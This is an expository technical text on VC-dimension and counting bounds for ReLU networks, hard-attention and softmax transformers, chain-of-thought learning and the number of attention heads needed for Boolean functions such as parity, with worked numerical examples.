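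His lower bound for polynomial units is a form of bit extraction without any switching. The polynomial (16/3)·x(1 − x) maps each of the intervals [0, ¼] and [¾, 1] onto [0, 1]. For any string of labels, we can therefore choose a starting number x so that repeatedly applying the polynomial gives values in the low and high intervals in the order given by the string. Each layer applies the polynomial once, so the depth of the network again determines how many labels it can read from one number.

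Whether breakpoints and high degree together can reach WL² is open. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues write that closing this gap "will require a different technique" from bit extraction. Their theorem does support that for piecewise linear units. For degree d and p pieces, however, its limit on the number of digits is

m ≤ L log₂(13p·d^((L+1)/2)·W/L),

which for d = 2 grows like L²/2. With about W stored weights, that many digits would be enough to reach WL². So the breakpoint argument leaves open whether bit extraction with squared units could close the gap.

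Neither gap appears to have narrowed since 2019. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues quoted the threshold and ReLU bounds unchanged. For higher degrees, *H²(Ω) A Priori Error Bounds for Boundary-Adapted PINNs Solving Elliptic Dirichlet Problems* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve differential equations, takes its bound for squared ReLU networks directly from the 2019 theorem.

### Special points and precise weights

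The 53-layer network can give any labels to its 10,000 points, each of which has 1,010 coordinates, with exactly two equal to 1 and the rest 0. The construction does not guarantee anything about the network's output on other inputs. For instance, if the first list held two 1s, the first unit would add two stored fractions, and carrying between digits would scramble both rows of labels.

Networks can also shatter less artificial point sets. *Neural Network Approximation* describes a ReLU network with one input, 11 units per layer and 15n + 2 layers that shatters on the order of n² equally spaced points. The regular spacing matters because it lets the network compute from a point's position where to find its label. *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) shows that shattering points exponentially close together can require a number of parameters proportional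 to the number of points.

Storing the labels in the weights also saves no space, since 1,000 weights of ten binary digits hold exactly 10,000 bits. A VC dimension far above W therefore depends on weights with many digits. The best network in the table needs 40 binary digits per weight, but the ordinary 32-bit format keeps only 24 significant ones. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows the same trade-off, where about √N parameters suffice to memorise N points, but each must have about √N bits, ignoring logarithms.

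The ramps also need large weights, because their slope is 1/ε = 2^(m+2), which is 4,096 for ten digits and over four trillion for 40. The strings 0111111111 and 1000000000 differ in their first digit but are only 2^(−10) apart as binary fractions, so a ramp that reads the first digit has to switch within that distance. *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) avoids this crowding by writing the labels in base 3 with only the digits 0 and 1. A string that begins with 0 then has a value below 1/6, and one that begins with 1 has a value of at least 1/3, so a ramp of slope 6 can tell them apart however long the strings are. The stored number still needs all its digits.

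Training is unlikely to find weights like these. The output of the 53-layer network is flat except on narrow ramps as one stored weight varies, so gradient descent, which follows the slope of the error, gets almost no indication of how to correct a wrong digit. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024), networks trained under realistic conditions could perfectly fit only training sets with far fewer examples than parameters, whereas the construction shatters several times more points than it has parameters. The amount they could fit also depended on the data and the optimiser, neither of which affects a worst-case count.

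## Counting for transformers with hard attention

A transformer uses the same W parameters for an input sequence of any length T, so it is not obvious how its VC dimension depends on T. The transformer consists of ReLU units, which the layer-by-layer count already covers, and attention, which moves information between positions in the sequence.

### What an attention head computes

The input is a list of T vectors, one per position. In a language model, each vector represents a token (a word or part of one) and includes a positional encoding that marks its place in the list. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices and adds biases, which gives a query, a key and a value. The score of position j for position i is the inner product of i's query and j's key. The head's output at position i is an average of the values, weighted according to these scores.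 In the causal form that language models use, this average includes only position i and earlier positions.

Suppose the query at position 3 is the number 2 and the keys at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 3 and 2. The scores are 2, 6 and 4. Softmax attention weights each value by the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the three exponentials, so the weights are 0.016, 0.867 and 0.117. Hard attention gives all the weight to the highest score, so the output is the value at position 2. If several positions tie for the highest score, the version that Yang and colleagues analyse averages their values, while other versions take the leftmost or the rightmost. Softmax attention approaches hard attention as all the scores are multiplied by a larger and larger constant.

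An attention layer contains several heads with separate matrices and adds up their outputs. A small ReLU network then processes the vector at each position, using the same weights for all positions. The attention layer and the ReLU network together form a block, and for transformers L is the number of blocks. After the last block, the sign of a weighted sum of the vector entries at the final position gives the yes/no answer.

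In the example, the query, keys and values all depend on the parameters. As long as position 2 has the highest score, the head outputs the value at position 2, which is a polynomial in the parameters if the head's inputs are. The scores affect only which position the head reads. A hard-attention head therefore switches between formulas as a ReLU unit does, but it can have many formulas instead of two. With softmax, the output always contains exponentials of the scores, so fixing the ranking does not make it polynomial.

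### Comparing every pair of keys

Yang and colleagues prove that a hard-attention transformer has VC dimension O(LW log(TW)). They fix m examples, each a sequence of T vectors, and split parameter space into regions, one block at a time. The step for each block starts from a region where every number entering the block is a polynomial in the parameters, for every example and position.

1. For every head, every example, every position i and every pair of positions that i can see, take the difference between the two scores that i gives them.
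2. Split the region according to whether each difference is positive, negative or zero. Within each part, every position has a fixed set of highest-scoring positions, so each head outputs a fixed average of polynomials.
3. Split again according to the signs of the inputs to the block's ReLU units, for every example and position, one hidden layer at a time, as in the count for ReLU networks.
4. Every switch in the block now has a fixed setting, so the numbers leaving the block are polynomials too, and the next block can begin.

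Ranking the scores at position i, which sees i positions, takes i(i − 1)/2 comparisons, one for each pair. Summing over all T positions gives (T + 1)T(T − 1)/6 comparisons per head and example, or about 1.7 × 10⁸ for T = 1,000. But the number of polynomials is inside the bracket in Warren's bound, so these comparisons add only about log₂(1.7 × 10⁸) ≈ 27 per parameter and block to the logarithm of the number of regions. Doubling the sequence length multiplies the comparisons by about eight and adds 3 to this term.

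The signs must be three-valued because ties are common. Without positional encoding, two positions that hold the same token have identical keys, so they tie at every parameter setting. The averaging rule divides by the number of tied positions, and recording the zeros makes that number constant within a region. The leftmost rule would need only yes/no signs that record whether a later position's score strictly exceeds an earlier one's.

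Yang and colleagues apply the bound 2(2edm/W)^W to these three-valued patterns, although that form of the bound is for yes/no patterns. Doubling the number of polynomials corrects this and does not change the theorem.

The degree grows only linearly with depth. If the numbers entering a block have degree D, the queries, keys and values have degree D + 1, and a score, which multiplies a query by a key, has degree 2D + 2. The score never enters the output, so the head's output has degree D + 1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer raises this to D + 3. The numbers leaving block ℓ therefore have degree at most 3ℓ, and the scores inside it have degree at most 6ℓ − 4. If the head multiplied the values by the scores, its output would have degree 3D + 3. The degree would then at least triple with every block and bring in a factor of L², as it does for squared ReLU units.

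The product over layers now has two factors per block, one for the attention comparisons and one for the ReLU switches, each with exponent W, and one more factor for the final outputs. Comparing it with 2^m and taking logarithms gives

m ≤ C·LW·(log m + log T + log L)

for some constant C, and solving for m gives O(LW log(TWL)). Since L is at most W, this simplifies to O(LW log(TW)).

A transformer with a million parameters in 12 blocks, each with eight heads and one hidden layer of 500 ReLU units, has VC dimension at most about 1.02 billion for T = 1,000 and about 1.07 billion for T = 2,000. These bounds come from solving the inequality numerically, with the doubled count for ties. The effective depth could replace L here, as it does for ReLU networks.

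*MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026) reuses this count to bound the pseudodimension of a transformer that ranks advertisements and posts in an auction.

### A table of all label strings in the input

The matching lower bound is of order LW log(TW/L). Like the bit-extraction networks, the construction stores labels in the digits of its weights. To read r digits, a ReLU network needs parameters to test 2^r intervals. A transformer can instead use one attention step to find the right row in a table of 2^r rows, which takes no parameters because the table is part of the input.

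Let B be the largest whole number with 2^B ≤ T − 1, so B = 9 for T = 1,000. There are n groups of examples, and each group has L batches of B examples, one batch per block. The last position of the sequence issues the query, and the other positions are numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. In the i-th example of a batch, position t holds t, −t² and the i-th binary digit of t. The B labels we want for a batch are the digits of a binary number s, so position s holds the label we want in each example.

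To look up position s, the head uses the query (2r, 1) and the keys (t, −t²), where r is a number stored at the last position. The score is 2rt − t² = r² − (t − r)², which is highest at the position nearest to r. The number r need not equal s, as long as it is less than ½ away. The construction uses this slack to pack the addresses for all L batches of a group into one number,

r = s₁ + s₂/(2T) + s₃/(2T)² + …

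The first block finds s₁, and its ReLU network computes 2T(r − s₁), which is s₂ + s₃/(2T) + …. The second block can then find s₂, and so on.

For example, if T = 9, then B = 3 and 2T = 18. If the labels are yes, no, yes in the first batch and no, yes, yes in the second, they are 5 and 6 in binary with the lowest digit first, so r = 5 + 6/18 ≈ 5.33. The scores at positions 4, 5 and 6 are about 26.7, 28.3 and 28.0, so the head reads position 5, whose digits are 1, 0, 1. The ReLU network then computes 18 × (5.33… − 5) = 6, the address for the second block. Each example also carries its batch number, and a small ReLU gate keeps only the digit from that block.

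Each group and each block uses a fixed number of parameters, so a constant fraction of the W parameters can store packed addresses, and the transformer shatters on the order of WL log T examples. With T = 1,000 and 12 blocks, one packed number determines 12 × 9 = 108 labels.

The other part of the lower bound comes from the ReLU units alone. If the last position attends only to itself, the transformer is an ordinary ReLU network acting on one vector, and bit extraction gives a VC dimension of order LW log(W/L). The larger of the two lower bounds is at least half their sum, which is of order LW log(TW/L). The upper and lower bounds therefore agree up to a constant factor unless the sequence is short and the depth is nearly as large as W.

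Benjamin Edelman and three co-authors had already shown in 2022 that the VC dimension must grow at least like log T, even with a fixed number of parameters. Log T could still have been a separate term, in which case going from a thousand positions to a million would add about 10 to the VC dimension, whatever the size of the network. The retrieval construction shows that log T multiplies LW, so with a million parameters and 12 blocks, the same change adds on the order of 120 million, before constants. Other researchers have proved bounds that do not grow with T, but these bounds limit the size of the weights instead of counting them, and one by Trauger and Tewari (2023) grows exponentially with depth.

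### Learning from chains of thought

A language model applies one transformer repeatedly, each time predicting a token and appending it to the sequence. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) defines a learning problem for this process. From a prompt of length T, the model generates T′ tokens, called a trace. The last token is the answer and the others are the chain of thought. The training data are prompts with complete traces, all generated by one member of the model class. At test time, only the answer is evaluated.

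Teacher forcing, the obvious learning rule, picks any parameter setting that correctly predicts every token of every training trace from the true tokens before it. Suppose there are only two tokens and the class of next-token predictors has VC dimension v. The m training traces contain mT′ prefixes, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma the class can label these in at most (emT′/v)^v ways. Those labels determine which traces a predictor reproduces, so the number of examples needed grows like v log T′.

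If the data contain only the answers, the learner doesn't know which prefixes the true model passed through. At step t there are 2^(t−1) candidates for each prompt, and the same calculation gives v·T′ instead of v log T′. This loss is unavoidable for some classes. Joshi and colleagues construct classes for which any learner with fewer than vT′/2 examples has, for some target, error at least 1/4 with probability at least 0.8. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) report in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that essentially every natural growth rate between constant and linear in T′ occurs for some class when only answers are visible. The right rate for transformers trained this way is an open question.

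For transformers trained on whole traces, substituting v = O(LW log((T + T′)W)) into the v log T′ bound would give a bound with a product of two logarithms. Yang and colleagues avoid this by counting regions of parameter space for all mT′ prefixes at once, which puts T′ inside the existing logarithm. For traces of 10,000 tokens, this saves a factor of about 13, ignoring constants. We also have to determine which of K possible tokens gets the highest final score, which takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons per prefix. With 100,000 possible tokens, that is about 5 billion comparisons, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 32.

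### Trace shattering and answer shattering

Yang and colleagues define two dimensions because the training data and the test have different requirements. A class trace-shatters a set of prompts if each prompt can be assigned a reference trace so that, for every subset of the prompts, some member of the class reproduces the reference traces on that subset and departs from them on all the other prompts. A class answer-shatters a set of prompts if each prompt can be assigned a fixed chain of thought so that, for every yes/no labelling, some member writes exactly those chains and then gives the labels as its answers. Each dimension is the size of the largest set shattered in that sense, and the answer-shattering dimension is at most the trace-shattering dimension.

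A class can trace-shatter many more prompts than it answer-shatters. Suppose each of n prompts has its own hidden bit, and the model writes that bit as its first token and then always answers yes. The class trace-shatters all n prompts, because the bits can be chosen to match or miss each first token independently. It answer-shatters none of them, because the answer is always yes and there is nothing to learn about it.

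Up to constants, teacher forcing succeeds with (S log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, where S is the trace-shattering dimension, because a predictor that reproduces whole traces also gets the answers right. Any learner needs on the order of A/ε examples, where A is the answer-shattering dimension. This lower bound holds because the chains of thought are fixed. If they varied with the parameters, a trace for one prompt could reveal information about the answers to others.

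For transformers, S is at most of order LW log((T + T′)W), as long as the vocabulary is at most polynomially large in W. The lower bound uses a model that writes a lookup table into its trace. To answer-shatter nine prompts, it writes all 512 strings of nine binary digits, one per row, and then copies a single digit as its answer. One parameter chooses the row, and a gate stops it from having any effect before the last step. Each prompt therefore has the same trace under all 512 labellings, and seeing eight prompts with their traces gives no information about the answer to the ninth. The trace has 5,168 tokens, including a short countdown from the prompt's number, which the last step uses to find the digit to copy.

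Packing addresses as before multiplies the number of prompts by order LW, so for some class of transformers any learner needs at least order LW log(T + T′)/ε examples. Yang and colleagues state the result as LW log((T + T′)W/L)/ε, but this form requires T′ to be at least of order LW log(W/L), or about 200 million tokens for a million parameters in 12 blocks. For shorter traces, LW log(T + T′) matches the upper bound on S up to a constant as long as T + T′ is at least some fixed power of W. Teacher forcing is then optimal for transformers in the sense that, on the worst class, no other use of the traces reduces the number of examples by more than a constant times log(1/ε).

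### Teacher forcing beyond transformers

Yang and colleagues left open whether teacher forcing is optimal for every class. A month later, Li (2026) proved in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* that it isn't. In a simplified version of his example, there are 2^q places, and each rule assigns yes to at most one of them. The true rule assigns no to all of them. Each prompt lists the half of the places that have a 1 in some chosen binary digit, and the model answers no or yes for each place in turn. The class has VC dimension 1.

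The training trace for each prompt lists half of the places and rules them out. If the learner has not seen u of the q prompts, 2^u places remain where a consistent rule could output yes, and each unseen prompt contains half of them. A rule chosen at random from the consistent ones therefore gets an unseen prompt wrong with probability 2^(u−1)/(2^u + 1), which is at least 1/3. The learner must see most of the q prompts before such a choice is safe, and q is about log₂ T′.

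A majority vote avoids the problem because the consistent rules make their mistakes in different places. At any single place in an unseen prompt, at most a third of them output yes, so the vote outputs no everywhere in the list. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) turns this into an algorithm that trains about log₂(2T′/δ) models by teacher forcing, each on a random resample of the data, and has them vote on every token. For T′ = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, that is 21 models. To avoid running all of them, one can then fit a single model to the vote's traces on extra unlabelled prompts.

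The table gives the number of examples needed for a two-token alphabet, omitting constants and the log(1/δ)/ε term. The dual VC dimension v* is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and functions exchanged, and it can be exponentially larger than v.

| Learner | Examples |
|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, any consistent model (Joshi and colleagues) | v log T′ · log(1/ε)/ε |
| Vote among models fitted to small subsamples (Hanneke and colleagues) | v·v* log(v·v*) · log(1/ε)/ε |
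| Graph of all traces the class can produce (Li) | v/ε |
| Vote among teacher-forced models (Altabaa and colleagues) | v/ε |

The last two rates match the rate required to learn to predict a single token. Li's learner must rebuild its graph for every new prompt, which is computationally infeasible, while the vote reaches the same rate with ordinary training runs. Neither result contradicts the lower bound for transformers, because v, the VC dimension of the next-token predictors on contexts of length up to T + T′, grows with log(T + T′) for transformers.

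### What the proof leaves out of a real transformer

The proof of the upper bound requires hard attention because it uses the fact that a head's output is polynomial once the ranking of the scores is fixed. This step fails for softmax attention, which would require an argument that can handle exponentials.

Layer normalisation, which most language models use, rescales each vector by its standard deviation. The standard deviation is the square root of a polynomial, so a normalised layer's outputs are no longer polynomials and the induction cannot continue. Without the square root, the division would be manageable, as it is for structured weight matrices. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, cause no difficulty.

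The bound also depends on the activation function. Many recent models use gated units, which multiply one linear function by a non-linear function of another. With a gated ReLU, the outputs are still polynomials on each region, but the degree at least doubles with every block, and the bound grows like WL² log T, up to other logarithmic factors.

The positional encoding is an arbitrary fixed function of the position, and its entries don't count towards W. The upper bound also holds if the model learns a separate vector for every position. The entries are then extra variables in the same polynomials, so W grows with T. With 1,000 positions and vectors of 64 numbers, this adds 64,000 parameters. Rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by fixed angles, leave the scores polynomial with the same degree. The lower bounds for chains of thought rely on the freedom to choose the encoding, because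 the lookup uses the coordinates t and −t² that the encoding supplies.

Exact real arithmetic matters most for the lower bound. A packed number with 12 addresses for T = 1,000 needs about 132 binary digits, and a 32-bit number can hold only two addresses. With 32-bit parameters, counting stored bits gives a crude upper bound of 32 million on the VC dimension of a million-parameter transformer, about 32 times less than the 1.02 billion from counting regions.

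## Counting for a single layer of softmax attention

A hard-attention head becomes polynomial once we fix the ranking of its scores, but a softmax head still contains exponentials. We can get polynomials from a single softmax layer if its inputs are symbols from a finite alphabet. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) does this to bound how many heads are needed to compute a yes/no function of n bits.

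### From exponentials to polynomials

Their model reads n bits followed by a fixed query token. Every combination of position and bit value has its own embedding vector, of any length. Each of the k heads scores all n + 1 tokens against the query token and takes the softmax average of their values. A linear read-out turns each head's average into a number, and the model outputs yes if the sum of the k numbers exceeds a threshold θ. The model has no feed-forward network.

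Position i holds either 0 or 1 and the query token never changes, so a head can give that position only two different scores. Let rᵢ(0) and rᵢ(1) be the exponentials of those scores, and let uᵢ(0) and uᵢ(1) be the numbers that the read-out assigns to the corresponding values. The query token adds one fixed pair, r_q and u_q. With one head and two bits, the answer on the input 01 is yes when

(r_q·u_q + r₁(0)·u₁(0) + r₂(1)·u₂(1)) / (r_q + r₁(0) + r₂(1)) > θ.

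The first move is to treat each r as a variable of its own. Inside the transformer it is the exponential of an inner product of parameter vectors, but the answer depends on the scores only through the r's. The second move is to multiply both sides by the denominator. A sum of exponentials is positive, so the inequality keeps its direction and becomes

r_q(u_q − θ) + r₁(0)(u₁(0) − θ) + r₂(1)(u₂(1) − θ) > 0.

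This is a polynomial of degree 2 in the model's 11 variables, and the other three inputs give polynomials in the same variables.

With two heads, the condition s₁/d₁ + s₂/d₂ > θ becomes s₁d₂ + s₂d₁ − θd₁d₂ > 0. Each numerator s is a sum of products r·u, so it is quadratic, and each denominator d is linear, so the degree is 3. With k heads, every term contains either one numerator and k − 1 denominators or θ and k denominators, so the degree is at most k + 1.

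Each head has 2n r's and 2n u's for the bits and two numbers for the query token. With k heads and the threshold θ, the function depends on at most W = 4kn + 2k + 1 numbers. Longer embedding vectors or more precise weights do not change this count. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that k heads never need embedding vectors longer than 2k + 1 to compute a function of this kind. Their limit on precision is much looser, allowing a number of bits per weight that is exponential in kn.

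### Why a second layer breaks the method

The renaming works because a head produces at most 2n + 1 different scores over all 2ⁿ inputs. A second layer acts on the outputs of the first, which mix all the bits, so its scores can be different for every input. Renaming them would take a new variable for each input and position. With 20 bits and one head in the second layer, that is about 22 million variables for about one million polynomials, too many for Warren's bound, which requires at least as many polynomials as variables.

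We could avoid the new variables by writing each second-layer score in terms of the first layer's variables, but this would bring back the exponential, applied to a ratio of polynomials. Dooley and colleagues treat stacked layers this way, using Khovanskii's results on exponentials instead of Warren's theorem.

The finite alphabet matters for the same reason. If the inputs are arbitrary real vectors, as in the VC-dimension bounds for hard attention, every example has its own scores even in the first layer. A large vocabulary is allowed but adds many variables. With 50,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions, each head has about 100 million variables.

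### Counting Boolean functions

A Boolean function of n bits assigns yes or no to each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. If we take all the inputs as our examples, then m = 2ⁿ and each Boolean function is a labelling. The number of functions that k heads can compute is therefore at most Warren's bound with degree k + 1,

2(2e·2ⁿ(k + 1)/W)^W.

The base-2 logarithm of the bracket is at most n plus a constant, and the exponent W is of order kn, so k heads can compute at most 2^(O(kn²)) functions. There are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions, so computing even a small fixed share of them takes at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n² heads. One factor of n in n² comes from the number of variables in a head, and the other comes from the logarithm of the number of inputs.

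Claude Shannon used the same comparison in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) to show that most Boolean functions need circuits with about 2ⁿ/n logic gates. There are finitely many circuits of a given size, so we can count them directly. Lecture notes from the University of Washington do this by specifying each gate by its two inputs. An attention head has infinitely many parameter settings, so we use Warren's bound to limit the number of sign patterns those settings can produce.

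The lower bound for circuits is essentially exact, since *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004) credits Oleg Lupanov with a proof that about 2ⁿ/n gates are enough to compute any function. There is still a gap between the lower and upper bounds for attention heads.

### Twenty bits

For n = 20 there are m = 1,048,576 inputs, and k heads have W = 82k + 1 variables and degree k + 1. At k = 794, W is 65,109 and the bracket is

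2e × 1,048,576 × 795/65,109 ≈ 69,607 ≈ 2^16.087.

The bound is then about 2^1,047,405, which is less than the 2^1,048,576 Boolean functions of 20 bits. Nearly all of these functions therefore need at least 795 heads, since 794 heads can compute fewer than one in 2^1,170 of them. At k = 795 the bound is about 2^1,048,724, which is more than the number of functions, so the count doesn't rule out that 795 heads can compute every function. The change is abrupt because each extra head adds 82 variables, and each variable adds about 16 to the exponent.

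For n = 20, 2ⁿ/n² is about 2,621, which overstates the result by a factor of three because it leaves out the constant. For large n, this calculation gives a constant of about 1/4.

Describing a head with fewer variables improves the constant. Because xᵢ is 0 or 1, rᵢ(xᵢ) equals rᵢ(0) + (rᵢ(1) − rᵢ(0))xᵢ, so the denominator is a linear function of the bits with n + 1 coefficients, and so is the numerator. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) derives this form for a model whose embeddings are sums of a token vector and a position vector, but the algebra is the same without that restriction. A head then has 42 variables instead of 82, and the count shows that some function of 20 bits needs at least 1,465 heads.

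Two of the 42 variables per head are still redundant, because we can scale the numerator and denominator so that the denominator's constant term is 1, and then move the numerator's constant into θ. With the remaining 40, the figure is 1,532.

### Enough heads for every function

Rajaraman and colleagues also show that 2ⁿ heads can compute any Boolean function of n bits. Every such function is a sum of products of bits with integer coefficients. For example, the XOR of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The construction uses one head for each product.

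To detect whether a chosen set of bits are all 1, the head gives the query token weight e^(−R/2) and value 1, where R is a large number. Every bit's token has value 0. A bit in the set has weight 1 if it is 0 and e^(−R) if it is 1. Bits outside the set have negligible weight. If the bits in the set are all 1, the query token gets almost all the attention and the head outputs nearly 1. If any of them is 0, that bit outweighs the query token and the output is nearly 0. The read-out multiplies each head's output by the coefficient of its product, adds the results and compares the total with ½.

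The read-out also multiplies each head's error by that head's coefficient, and the absolute values of the coefficients can sum to 3ⁿ. The total error must stay below ½, which holds if each head's error is below 1/(2·3ⁿ). For n = 20, R = 52 is enough.

There are 2ⁿ − 1 products, not counting the constant, so 1,048,575 heads suffice for 20 bits. The hardest function needs between 1,532 and 1,048,575 heads. Rajaraman and colleagues do not close this gap, and they point out that a single layer, unlike a circuit, cannot reuse intermediate results.

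### Points to check in the proof

Warren's original theorem counts cells, in which no polynomial is zero, but a transformer's total may equal θ exactly on some inputs. Rajaraman and colleagues remove these ties by raising θ by less than the smallest amount by which any yes input's total exceeds it. Every yes stays a yes, and every tie, which already counted as a no, now has a total strictly below θ. Since θ is one of the variables, the adjusted setting is another point in the same space. Lowering θ would turn the ties into yeses and change the function.

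This step is unnecessary with the bound 2(2emd/W)^W, which treats zero as a "no", as Bartlett and colleagues do. If we remove the ties and use the cell bound (4emd/W)^W instead, the figure for 20 bits drops from 795 to 749.

Warren's bound requires the number of inputs, 2ⁿ, to be at least the number of variables, W. For 20 bits this holds up to 12,787 heads, so the calculation above is valid. For 5 bits it fails with two heads, which have 45 variables for 32 inputs. When W exceeds 2ⁿ, the general proof instead uses the trivial bound of 2^(2ⁿ) functions. The theorem still holds, because k is then at least of order 2ⁿ/n, which is more than the theorem requires.

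In a transformer, the r's are always positive, and they satisfy further constraints if each embedding is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. We ignore these constraints and let the W variables take any real values. Some of these settings correspond to no transformer, so the polynomials' signs there don't represent answers. But every transformer corresponds to some point in this space, so the number of sign patterns over the whole space is an upper bound on the number of functions. Leaving out a variable that affects the answer would invalidate the proof, because the count could then miss some functions.

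Multiplying by the denominators is also valid, since they need to be positive only at settings that come from a transformer.

### Parity, a function the count cannot name

The count shows that nearly all functions need many heads, but it doesn't identify one that does. To show that a particular function is hard, we have to use something about the function itself. Rajaraman and colleagues do this for parity, which is true when the input has an odd number of 1s, and show that k heads cannot compute the parity of k + 1 bits.

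The case k = 1 is XOR. With one head and two bits, the polynomial P for an input is a constant plus one term that depends on the first bit and another that depends on the second, so P(00) + P(11) = P(01) + P(10). XOR requires P(01) and P(10) to be positive and the other two to be zero or negative, so the two sides cannot be equal.

In general, clearing the denominators gives a polynomial whose terms are products of k factors, apart from θ. Each factor depends on at most one bit, so every term is independent of at least one of the k + 1 bits. We add up the polynomials for all 2^(k+1) inputs, with a plus sign if the number of 1s is odd and a minus sign if it is even. Flipping a bit that a term does not depend on leaves the term unchanged but reverses its sign in the sum, so its contributions cancel in pairs and the total is zero. If the heads computed parity, the polynomials would be positive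 for inputs with an odd number of 1s and zero or negative for the others, so the total would be positive rather than zero.

The argument holds for any embedding length and precision. It also applies to other tasks that can encode parity. For example, k heads cannot follow a chain of k + 1 references back through a sequence, a task called multi-hop induction.

Conversely, k heads can compute the parity of k bits. Let c be the number of 1s in the input. The construction gives head j a total attention weight of c + j, so its contribution is a linear function of c divided by c + j. For two bits, one suitable score is

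8.75/(c + 2) − 3.75/(c + 1) − 1,

which is −0.375, about 0.042 and −0.0625 for c = 0, 1 and 2. It is positive only when exactly one bit is 1. For more bits, the score is a ratio of two polynomials in c whose numerator has a root between each pair of neighbouring whole numbers from 0 to k. Splitting the ratio into partial fractions gives one term per head.

Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, had already shown, also by clearing softmax denominators, that computing the parity of n bits with a linear read-out requires at least n/4 heads. Hsu's model also allows the query to depend on the last bit and the read-out to be a ratio of polynomials of degree p. With such a read-out, the number of heads times p must be at least n/4. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, then proved that with a polynomial read-out,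 the number of heads times the degree must be at least n. This bound is exact, so five heads with a read-out of degree 4 can compute the parity of 20 bits.

These results depend on a simple read-out. Hsu notes that a single head can compute parity if a ReLU network that grows with n processes its output. Every ordinary transformer block contains such a network.

The table compares parity with the count, using 4n + 2 variables per head as in the first calculation for 20 bits.

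| Input bits n | Heads that parity needs | Heads that some function needs, by counting | Heads that suffice for every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 255 |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 4,095 |
| 13 | 13 | 16 | 8,191 |
| 16 | 16 | 80 | 65,535 |
| 20 | 20 | 795 | 1,048,575 |

Parity gives the stronger lower bound up to 12 bits. From 13 bits on, the count proves that harder functions exist, and the difference grows exponentially.

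### The limits of the polynomial-degree argument

We can restate the parity argument in terms of threshold degree, the lowest degree of a polynomial in the input bits whose sign gives the function's output. Here the r's and u's are constants and the bits are the variables, so clearing the denominators of k heads leaves a polynomial of degree at most k instead of k + 1. A function of threshold degree t therefore needs at least t heads. Parity of n bits has threshold degree n, so it needs at least n heads.

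This method cannot prove a bound above n, because every function of n bits is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most n. Symmetric functions, whose answer depends only on the number of 1s in the input, never need more than n heads. Viswanathan and colleagues show that the number of heads a symmetric function needs equals the number of times its answer changes as the count of 1s goes from 0 to n. Majority changes once, so it needs one head, while parity changes n times and needs n heads.

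Other functions can need more heads than their threshold degree. Viswanathan and colleagues give a function of ten bits with threshold degree 2 that needs at least three heads. It compares two groups of five bits through a quadratic polynomial. Two heads would have to match the polynomial's signs with a sum of two products of linear functions, and Viswanathan and colleagues prove that no such sum exists. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found the example and its proof, which has been checked in the proof language Lean.

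That improves the lower bound for one function from two heads to three, but by the counting argument almost every function of ten bits needs at least four. Rajaraman and colleagues list as open the problem of describing an explicit family of functions that needs exponentially many heads. Circuit complexity has the same difficulty, since Shannon's argument shows that almost every function needs a large circuit without exhibiting one that does.

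## Sigmoids, deep softmax transformers and activations with no bound

We could replace the exponentials in one softmax layer with new variables because a head that reads symbols has only finitely many scores. A sigmoid network that reads real numbers has a different exponential for every example, and no change of variables makes its outputs polynomial. Warren's sum over subsets of surfaces still applies to such networks, but Milnor's theorem no longer bounds the number of pieces in each intersection. We need a replacement bound that allows exponentials, and for some activation functions no such bound exists.

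### Where renaming stops working

A hidden unit with the sigmoid activation σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), weights wⱼ and bias b outputs 1/(1 + B·P) on inputs that are 0 or 1. Here B = e^(−b), and P is the product of Vⱼ = e^(−wⱼ) over the inputs that equal 1. With the B's and V's as variables, the output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of ratios of polynomials. The denominators are positive, so we can multiply through by them without changing the sign and then use Warren's bound, as for softmax.

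Whole-number inputs also work, because an input of 7 just raises Vⱼ to the seventh power, and the bound grows only logarithmically with the degree. For such networks with bounded inputs, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives a VC dimension proportional to W, up to logarithmic factors. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) covers Boolean inputs when only the biases can change. The V's are then constants, and the VC dimension is at most of order h log h, where h is the number of gates.

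The method fails for an input of √2 because V to the power √2 is not a polynomial. With a second hidden layer or a second attention layer, it fails even for Boolean inputs.

### Counting solutions when exponentials appear

Bézout's theorem limits the number of isolated solutions of polynomial equations. Khovanskii proved a version for equations that also contain exponentials. Suppose r equations in N variables are polynomials of degree at most D in the variables and in q exponentials of linear functions. If their solutions form a smooth set of dimension N − r, the number of connected pieces is at most

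2^(q(q−1)/2) · D^r · S^(N−r) · ((N − r + 1)S − (N − r))^q, where S = rD + N − r + 1.

With no exponentials and as many equations as variables, this is Bézout's bound, D^N. For the equation eˣ = x + 2, N, r, q and D all equal 1, so S = 2 and the bound is 2, which is the actual number of solutions.

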